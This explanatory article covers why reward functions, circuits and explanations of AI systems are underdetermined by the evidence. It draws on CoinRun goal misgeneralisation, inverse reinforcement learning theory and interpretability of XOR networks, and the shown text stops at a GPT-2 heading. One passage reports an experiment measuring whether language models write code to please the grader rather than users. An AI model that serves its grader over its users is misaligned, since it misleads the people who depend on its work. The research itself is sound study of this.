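# Choosing among reward functions, circuits and explanations that fit the evidence equally well

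## What it means for different accounts to fit the same evidence

Researchers trying to work out what an artificial agent is aiming at, or how a neural network arrives at its answers, usually find that more than one explanation fits their observations. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and philosophers of science call it underdetermination. In AI systems, many reward functions can account for the same behaviour, many parts of one network can reproduce the same result, and several explanations of a single output can all pass the tests for accuracy. The choice among them matters because explanations that fit everything observed so far can still make different predictions about situations nobody has tried.

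The standard example comes from CoinRun, a small video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play the game. This method adjusts a network so that it collects more of some numerical score, and here the only way to score was to reach the coin, which earned 10 points. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent got there reliably. When the researchers put the coin at random places in new levels, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end.

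The score was correct and always rewarded only the coin. But an agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to go right would both have done well in every training level, so the score could not distinguish between them, and training happened to produce the second. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The problem largely went away when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

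Moving the coin doesn't cleanly test whether an agent is seeking it, because an agent heading right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run of the experiment in which the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the standard agent's learned skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

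### Rewards, policies and circuits

A *state* is everything about the game at one instant that matters for what happens next, such as the layout of the level and where the player is. An *action* is a move open to the agent, and a *transition* is one step of play: a state, an action, and the state that follows. The environment fixes how likely each transition is. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a *reward function* gives a number to each state, action or transition. Since rewards arrive at different times, a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. If R₀ is the reward on the first step, R₁ on the next and so on, the total is

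G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a coin worth 10 that lies 100 steps away counts for about 3.7 now. A policy is optimal for a reward function in a given environment if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour is optimal. IRL can also be applied to animals. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse. We already know the CoinRun agent's *training reward*, the score its designers used, but an observer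 who applied IRL to its behaviour on the new levels would infer a different reward function.

Researchers with access to a network's internals can also ask which calculation produces its behaviour. The *computation graph* is a diagram of the network whose nodes are artificial neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that researchers hypothesise carries out a particular task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require only that a circuit contain at least one path from inputs to outputs. They score it by its circuit error, the share of test inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. A circuit with zero error is *faithful* by that test. Faithfulness always means agreement with what the model computes, as measured by a stated test, and a circuit can pass one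 test and fail another.

Several of these tests interfere with the network while it runs. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation (the number or numbers it outputs) with zero, its average, or a value from another input. *Activation patching* copies a component's activation from the run on one input into the run on another. For example, a researcher might record one neuron's activation in a level where the coin is on the left and paste it into a run where the coin is on the right. If the agent turns round, the neuron has some influence on direction, at least in those two levels.

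### Four kinds of evidence

Two accounts are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same evidence of a stated kind. Accounts that this evidence cannot separate form an *equivalence class*. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence and the researcher's assumptions together determine its value, and *partially identifiable* if they only narrow it to a set of possible values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, so the number of oranges is partially identifiable. If a receipt also showed that they bought eight pieces of fruit, the number of oranges would be identifiable, because only two oranges and six apples would fit.

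Whether different accounts fit equally well depends on the evidence considered. For AI systems, there are roughly four kinds of evidence, each requiring more access to the model, or more control over the situations it encounters, than the one before.

Behaviour in one environment is the poorest kind of evidence. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find a smaller reward in another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both accounts predict the same steps from every starting point in that maze, so watching the agent for longer would not help to tell them apart.

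Observing behaviour in several environments does help. An experimenter who moves the walls can find a layout in which the agent's route shows that y is rewarding after all. Another layout shows how the agent trades x against y, preferring y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a similar experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" when the intended goal and the substitute lead to different behaviour in them. One distinguishing level rarely leaves only one explanation. The moved coin ruled out "get the coin" but left both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and it did so in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which favours "go right". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential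 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to try to predict from the training which behaviour will carry over.

Some accounts differ over what the model is responding to, and changing its situation cannot distinguish them as long as its beliefs stay the same. A language model might write good code because its users want good code, or because it expects the grader, meaning whatever scores its work, to reward it. As long as users and the grader want the same thing, the model behaves the same way under both accounts. The third kind of evidence comes from changing the model's beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that further trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set,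 the grader rewarded a certain way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred a different way. The other set swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes loops the way its grader prefers, that is evidence of sensitivity to the grader in particular. Without the conflict between authorities, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it infers that users like it too, or because the documents brought the style to mind.

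The fourth kind is the response to changes inside the network, made by ablation, patching and similar methods. It can distinguish accounts that predict the same output for every ordinary input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet near them does. The researchers also warn against treating observation of a network's internals as an intervention. Suppose the activations in one layer of a language model accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. That layer may cause the refusal, or something earlier in the network may cause both the refusal and those activations. Unlike reading the activations, replacing them and watching the output directly tests whether the layer causes the refusal.

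Even the fourth kind may leave more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits and several algorithms that passed the strictest tests in a tiny network that computes XOR, the logical function "one or the other but not both". By their definition, two explanations conflict only if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but posit different computations or put the same computation in different places. An engineer's account and a programmer's account of the same device can both be right, because they simplify it for different purposes.

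### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of this ambiguity can be ignored. If four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh show that an agent maximising the first set behaves identically, in every possible environment, to an agent maximising the second. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. (Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.) They call the ambiguity between x and y in the maze experimental unidentifiability, because it reflects the choice of experiment, and further experiments can remove it.

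Ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates agree on every case of interest, including new ones, so whether it does harm depends on the use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) states the condition exactly. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) what one wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

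Even a small change in the environment can make reward functions that fit the same evidence disagree. Suppose a jump from a ledge lands the agent on a left platform half the time and a right platform half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either landing, and another gives 101 for the left and −99 for the right. The expected reward is 1 under both. If the level is altered so that every jump lands on the right, the jump is worth 1 under the first function and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a broad class of data, including demonstrations by an optimal agent. If an action's transition probabilities change, reward functions that fit the original data can give it any expected reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. It concerns only what the data guarantee, so a particular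 learning algorithm may well pick a sensible reward function anyway.

In practice the candidates often fit the evidence only nearly equally well, and there may be a whole range of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. Apples earned reward and shields never did, so the training data could distinguish "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters", but an agent following either rule would have scored well. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone partway through. The agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it did not ignore apples, so its behaviour lay somewhere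 between the two rules.

### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in science for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it contrastive underdetermination, meaning that for any evidence that supports a theory, there may be other theories that the same evidence also supports. It may last only until better evidence arrives, as with the coin, or it may be permanent. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes rivals that fit the data in hand, which one can always construct, from rivals that share every observational consequence, which is a much stronger demand. Classical mechanics has a pair that seems to meet it. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by the positions and velocities of its particles, and the Hamiltonian by their positions and momenta. For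 a large and well-behaved class of systems, each description translates into the other and the two agree on every path the particles can take, so no measurement of the motion could favour either. Most physicists conclude that they are one theory in two notations. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, replies that the mathematical and metaphysical differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories. According to Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, the answer depends on what one means by "equivalent" and on which mathematical structure one counts as part of each theory; he gives one reading on which they are equivalent and two on which they are not. When two accounts fit the same evidence, it therefore makes sense to ask whether they are distinct before asking which is right.

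### Which account to use, and which is true

Making a calculation easier is a good reason for a physicist to use the Hamiltonian formulation, but it is not a reason to think that momentum is more real than velocity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen went further and held that science aims only at theories that are right about what we can observe, whether or not the rest is true. One can take either attitude toward a trained network. Which account to use for predicting or controlling the model is a separate question from which account is true of it.

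Much of the work on goals is explicitly about which account to use. For Shah and colleagues, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Several goals can meet that condition at once, and none of them has to be represented inside the model. Langosco and colleagues have a more formal test, which compares two ways of predicting a run of behaviour. The system is treated either as an agent, averaging over the reward functions it might be pursuing, or as a device, averaging over the rules it might be following. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it kept going to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random once off it. The method needs a prior over possible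 goals, and the calculations soon become unmanageable in larger environments. Even a probability of 1 would mean only that "agent" is the better predictive description.

The CoinRun network shows that an account can predict what an agent will do without settling what goal the network has. The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Training uses the critic's estimates to guide the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, and the estimates were highest at the end of the level. In the levels with the permeable wall, they peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked on through it. "Go right" therefore fits the actor, while "go to the wall" fits the critic. "Go right" is enough to predict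 where the agent will run, but anyone who wants to know the network's goal must first explain why one of the two outputs should count for more than the other.

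## Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

Suppose an observer has watched an agent for long enough to know its policy exactly. The observer also knows how each action changes the environment, how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, and which *planner* (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) it uses. Only the reward function is unknown. Even under these near-ideal conditions for IRL, many reward functions fit the policy. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it minimises. In the 1970s, economists studied similar questions as they tried to infer utility functions from observations.

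*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, in any environment, is optimal for at least one reward function. One way to build such a function is to give 0 for each action the policy sometimes takes in a state and −1 for each action it never takes there. The agent then does best by behaving as it already does. Even a machine that follows a table of randomly chosen moves is optimal for a reward function built this way. Finding a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent has a goal.

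### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, so in an environment with n states, R is a column of n numbers. P_π is a table with one row for each state, listing the probability of each next state when the agent follows its policy. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when

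(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a. I is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold for each of the n entries.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, in which P_π² gives the probabilities of being in each state two steps ahead, and so on. Multiplying this sum by R gives V, the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. P_πV is then the expected value of the next state under the policy, and P_aV is the expected value if the agent instead takes action a once and then returns to the policy. So the condition is that no single departure from the policy, in any state, leads to a next state with higher expected value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives it from Bellman's principle that a policy is optimal when no such one-step departure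 improves on it. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. The all-zero reward function therefore fits every policy in every environment, because no action is better than any other. A reward function that gives the same number in every state fits for the same reason.

Even without these degenerate cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms. The action "left" puts it in the left room and "right" puts it in the right room, wherever it was before, and the agent always chooses "right". Let x be the reward for being in the left room and y the reward for being in the right one. The right room has value y/(1 − γ), the left room has value x + γy/(1 − γ), and the condition reduces to y ≥ x. The observer learns that the reward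 in the right room is at least as high as in the left, but not how large the difference is.

If two reward functions satisfy the condition, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell chose from these solutions the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero function whenever another function fits. But the behaviour is no evidence that the agent's own reward function makes the difference between good and bad actions as large as possible.

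### Potential shaping

Some reward functions that fit the same behaviour look very different. Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards as hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. Carelessly chosen hints can distract the agent. If approaching the goal earns a bonus and retreating carries no penalty, the agent may do best by walking back and forth. Potential shaping avoids this by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. Φ(s) is the potential of state s, which the agent gains when it enters the state and gives back when it leaves.

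To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, and if the run ends, it is zero because terminal states have zero potential by definition. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies for every set of transition probabilities.

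A small example shows how much the individual rewards can change. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In state A, "go" leads to state B and "stop" ends the episode. In B, both actions end the episode, but "go" reaches a goal worth 1 and "stop" earns nothing. Φ is 2 in B and 0 everywhere else. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward from acting optimally afterwards.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value under true reward | Value under shaped reward |
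|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "go" | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, "stop" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, "go" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, "stop" | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

"Go" is better than "stop" by 0.9 in A and by 1 in B under both reward functions. An optimal agent therefore behaves the same way under either, as does any agent whose choices depend only on these gaps. Someone shown only the shaped rewards, however, might describe an agent that is drawn to B and finds the goal unpleasant.

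If the two buttons in A are swapped, "stop" leads to B and "go" ends the episode. Under the true reward function, "stop" is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "go" is worth 0, so the agent should press "stop". But if the observer has stored the shaped rewards by state and action, as in the table, "go" in A still earns 1.8, even though it now ends the episode. "Stop" earns 0 and leads to B, where the best available reward is −1, so it is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. An agent that followed the shaped function would therefore press "go" and never reach the goal.

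The trouble comes from how the observer stored the rewards. If the observer had kept the shaping formula itself, the 1.8 would apply to the move from A to B, whichever button produced it. Both functions would then favour "stop" after the swap. However, "stop" never led from A to B in the original environment, so the observed behaviour could not show the reward for making that move with "stop".

Whether the true and shaped functions are two notations for one goal therefore depends on whether rewards are assigned to transitions or to states and actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions on transitions rank all gambles over future histories identically, from every starting state, exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Two such functions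 also rank policies identically whatever the environment's transition probabilities, provided that the discount factor stays the same, so the difference between them is nearly one of notation. If rewards are assigned to states and actions instead, an experimenter could tell the true function from the shaped one by swapping two buttons.

### Why noisy choices carry more information

An optimal agent in state B presses "go" every time, whether the reward for reaching the goal is 1 or 1,000, so an observer can't tell from its choices how large the reward is. An observer can learn more from an agent that sometimes presses "stop", as long as the agent makes this mistake less often when it loses more reward by doing so.

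Researchers often model such an agent as *entropy-regularised*. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices: it is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. At every step the agent receives its reward r(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of its choice, where λ is a positive number that sets how much randomness is worth. Let V(s) be the most it can expect from state s onward, entropy included, and let E[V(s')] be the average of V over the possible next states. The best policy is then

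π(a|s) = exp([r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)]/λ)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Every action has some chance, and better actions have exponentially higher chances. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows π, λ, γ and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function, and for an agent maximising that function, the observed policy is optimal and V is the value function. To check this, they compare the chosen V with the agent's real value function. The largest absolute difference between the two is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero, because γ is less than 1.

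The formula therefore gives every reward function that fits. Its last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next states. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function on states and actions has nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of V for each state.

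In the two-state example with λ = 1, the agent presses "go" in B about 73% of the time. The logarithm of the odds, 0.73 to 0.27, is 1, so the observer can tell that "go" is better than "stop" by exactly 1. If the goal were worth 3, the agent would press "go" about 95% of the time. The observer needs to know λ to infer this difference, since a goal worth 10 with λ = 10 would also produce 73%. Noise unrelated to the reward doesn't help. If an otherwise optimal agent pressed a random button one time in ten, the observer would learn no more than from an optimal agent.

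Different choices of V can imply quite different motives for the same behaviour. On one account, the agent in A presses "go" about 77% of the time because B gives it a chance at the goal. But the observer could also set V to zero everywhere, which makes each action's reward the logarithm of its probability, or about −0.27 for "go" in A and −1.45 for "stop". On this account, the agent presses "go" because it prefers pressing "go", regardless of where the button leads. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in this environment but different behaviour if the buttons in A are swapped. The agent that seeks the goal would then press "stop" about 77% of the time, while the agent that prefers the button would press "go" as often as before.

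Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental difficulty of IRL. They note that many existing methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, which means choosing a constant value function V. This choice is convenient for reproducing the behaviour, but the behaviour is equally consistent with any other V. If the observer can watch the same agent in sufficiently different environments, the only remaining ambiguity is a single constant.

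### How ambiguous each source of evidence is

People infer rewards from human preferences as well as from policies. In a common method, also used to train language models on human feedback, people see two pieces of behaviour and choose the better one. Skalse and colleagues compare these sources of evidence by their *invariances*, the changes one can make to a reward function without changing the data. A source that allows more changes leaves more ambiguity about the reward function.

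Potential shaping is one such change, and *redistribution* is another. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same, which is how the two reward functions for the jump from a ledge differed. It also includes any change to the rewards for transitions that cannot happen.

The widest of these invariances is the *optimality-preserving transformation*. It gives each state s an arbitrary value Ψ(s) and sets new rewards so that an action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals Ψ(s) if the action is optimal and is less than Ψ(s) otherwise. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so an optimal agent's behaviour can't reveal how bad the actions it avoids are.

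The table lists their main results, from the most ambiguous source to the least, for an agent that can reach every state and an observer with unlimited data. A trajectory is a complete run, and a fragment is any stretch of one. "Noisy" means that the probability of people picking the better option rises with the difference in total reward, according to a known formula.

| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward function that leave it the same |
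|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| A Boltzmann or entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to impossible transitions |
| The exact total reward of each whole trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states, and changes to impossible transitions |
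| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |

A Boltzmann agent calculates how good each action would be if it acted optimally from then on, and chooses at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. An entropy-regularised agent also accounts for its own future randomness. The two can behave differently with the same reward function, but their behaviour leaves exactly the same ambiguity about what that function is.

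Comparisons of fragments are best at distinguishing between reward functions because shaping cancels out only over complete runs. In the two-state example, the step from A to B has a reward of 0 under the true rewards and 1.8 under the shaped ones. A person comparing that step with no step would be indifferent under the true rewards and would usually prefer the step under the shaped ones.

This result depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes, because we infer the size of each difference from the error rate. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the trajectories. Suppose one reward function gives three trajectories totals of 0, 1 and 3, while another gives them 0, 2 and 3. Error-free comparisons would be identical under both. But suppose the agent had to choose between getting the middle trajectory for certain and an even chance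 of the best or the worst, worth 1.5 on average. The gamble is better under the first function, and the middle trajectory is better under the second.

If the environment stays the same, the ambiguity left by the sources in the table does not prevent us from finding an optimal policy, except possibly when the source is error-free comparisons.

Skalse and Abate show that an optimal policy is almost never enough to determine how a reward function ranks all policies. If "stop" in B carried a reward of 0.9 or −5 instead of 0, the optimal policy would still be to press "go" twice. But reaching B and then stopping would be better than stopping in A if the reward were 0.9, and worse if it were −5. This difference matters when an agent trained on the inferred reward fails to find the best policy, as often happens in practice. Boltzmann and entropy-regularised policies, by contrast, do determine the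 ranking.

The earlier result about altered transition probabilities applies to every source that allows redistribution, including all the policies in the table. It affects comparisons of fragments less, because a person could directly compare landing on the left platform with landing on the right one. But these comparisons still give no information about transitions that were impossible before the probabilities changed.

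Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some ambiguity that the other leaves. In a single environment this helps only to a limited extent, because most of the sources they studied leave much the same ambiguity.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right planner, but real people are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann. An observer who must infer both the planner and the reward function faces even more ambiguity. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard planner is robust to, and show that even an observer with a nearly right planner can infer a badly wrong reward function.

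An observer who assumes that an agent always acts optimally cannot treat any of its actions as mistakes. If the agent presses "stop" in B 27% of the time, the observer must conclude that "stop" is just as good as "go".

The Boltzmann assumption allows more error. It still leads to the right optimal policy as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of its mistakes. Recovering the ranking of all policies is harder, because the observer can be wrong only about how noisy a Boltzmann agent is or, for an entropy-regularised agent, about the weight on entropy.

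Errors about the discount factor are much more serious. Suppose the agent in the two-state example discounts by 0.95 per step, but the observer assumes 0.9. The agent presses "go" in both states. One reward function that fits under the observer's assumption is the true one shaped with Φ(B) = 20. It gives 18 for "go" in A, 0 for "stop" in A, −19 for "go" in B and −20 for "stop" in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, "go" in A is worth 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward function. With the agent's real discount factor, it is worth 18 − 0.95 × 19 = −0.05, which is less than the 0 for stopping. The optimal action in A under the inferred reward function is then "stop", although the agent presses "go". Even a small error can cause this if the potential is large enough. With Φ(B) = 1,000, a real discount factor of 0.901 is enough.

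Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can infer a reward function that is far from the true one. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the distance between a reward function and its exact opposite, no bound on the error below 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake. This holds for all three standard planners and for any other planner with the same invariances. For the discount factor, the result also requires that the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next.

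Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. With λ = 1, an agent for which the goal is worth 0.001 presses "go" in B 50.025% of the time, and one for which it is worth −0.001 does so 49.975% of the time. Their optimal policies are opposites, but an observer would need an enormous number of observations to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not rule out such weak preferences, because adding the same large shaping term to both functions can make them as large as one likes without changing either policy.

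These worst-case results show that the data do not prevent a large error, but a given algorithm may not make one. An algorithm that preferred small rewards, for example, would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that some of the failures disappear if the observer considers only certain kinds of reward function, such as those that reward a single transition. That helps only if the agent's real reward function is of the same kind, and the observer cannot learn this from the behaviour alone. Some experimental evidence suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Skalse and Abate cite Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them.

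A model of human behaviour may assume the wrong shape of discounting as well as the wrong rate. Standard planners discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant, so that value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

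With such discounting, an agent can be rational in several ways. A *resolute* agent buys the membership and exercises, because it sticks to its original plan. A *naïve* agent buys it but then goes home, because it doesn't foresee that its preferences will change. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and goes home without buying. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and saw the naïve agent buy a membership and never use it would have to conclude that buying a membership was not a cost, and perhaps that it was a pleasure in itself.

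Knowing the right planner would not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate give each kind of agent Boltzmann-style noise and ask whether the observer can work out what the agent would do if it discounted exponentially, which is one natural reading of what the person wants on reflection. In nearly all environments where every episode must end, the observer cannot do this, even with unlimited data, unless the first step of the agent's discounting happens to match the exponential rate. For every reward function, another produces exactly the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

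## Why one network contains many circuits for the same task

Researchers who study a neural network have more evidence than an observer who infers a reward function, who usually sees only what an agent does. They can also read every weight, record every activation and rerun the network on any input, yet they often find several circuits that pass the same tests. Networks tend to have far more connections than a task needs, and their components add their contributions together, so different sets of components can produce the same total.

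### Finding the circuit first or the algorithm first

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In the first, which they call "where-then-what", researchers search for a circuit with zero circuit error, then ask what it computes. If the network has learned a logical function, they can try to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They pick a cut-off for each neuron, count activations above it as true and those below it as false, and check that one gate accounts for the neuron's behaviour on every input.

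The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm that could perform the task and looks for neurons that might hold each of its intermediate results. The researchers test the chosen neurons with an interchange intervention. They replace the neurons' activations with those from a second input, replace the algorithm's intermediate result with its value on that same input, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's. The match is perfect if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

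### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to networks small enough to list every candidate. In one network trained to compute XOR, they found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and reading.

A made-up circuit shows how one set of neurons can be interpreted in two ways. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. One hidden neuron computes h₁ = max(0, 3a − 2b), and the other computes h₂ = max(0, 3b − 2a). The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is more than 2.5.

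| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 2 for both hidden neurons, h₁ is true only for "a and not b", h₂ is true only for "b and not a", and the output neuron is an OR gate. With a cut-off of 0.5, h₁ is true whenever a is 1 and h₂ whenever b is 1, so the hidden neurons pass on the inputs and the output neuron alone computes XOR. Both readings are correct for all four inputs, but they put the computation in different places. They differ in more than notation, whereas calling a neuron's low activation "true" and renaming the gates to match would change only the notation.

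An interchange intervention can distinguish between these two readings. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on a = 0, b = 0 and copies in h₁ = 1 from the run on a = 1, b = 1. The sum is 1, so the output stays at 0. The first reading predicts this, because its cut-off is above 1 and h₁ therefore still counts as false. On the second reading, h₁ is now true and h₂ is false, so the output should have changed to 1.

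The second strategy has this test built in, but it also leaves more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues gave it only two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are matches between an algorithm and parts of the network that pass every swap and include no superfluous neurons. Both algorithms passed, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place. In all, they found four kinds of ambiguity: several circuits for one behaviour, several readings of one circuit, several algorithms for one network, and several locations for one algorithm.

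Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as they made the network's layers wider. The number of candidate circuits also grows quickly with width. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons and one output has k² + 3k connections, each of which a circuit can include or leave out. That allows 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, subsets when k is 3, and 2²⁸, or about 270 million, when k is 4. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. The researchers also found ambiguity outside logic puzzles, counting 3,209 circuits in one part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

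### Circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap

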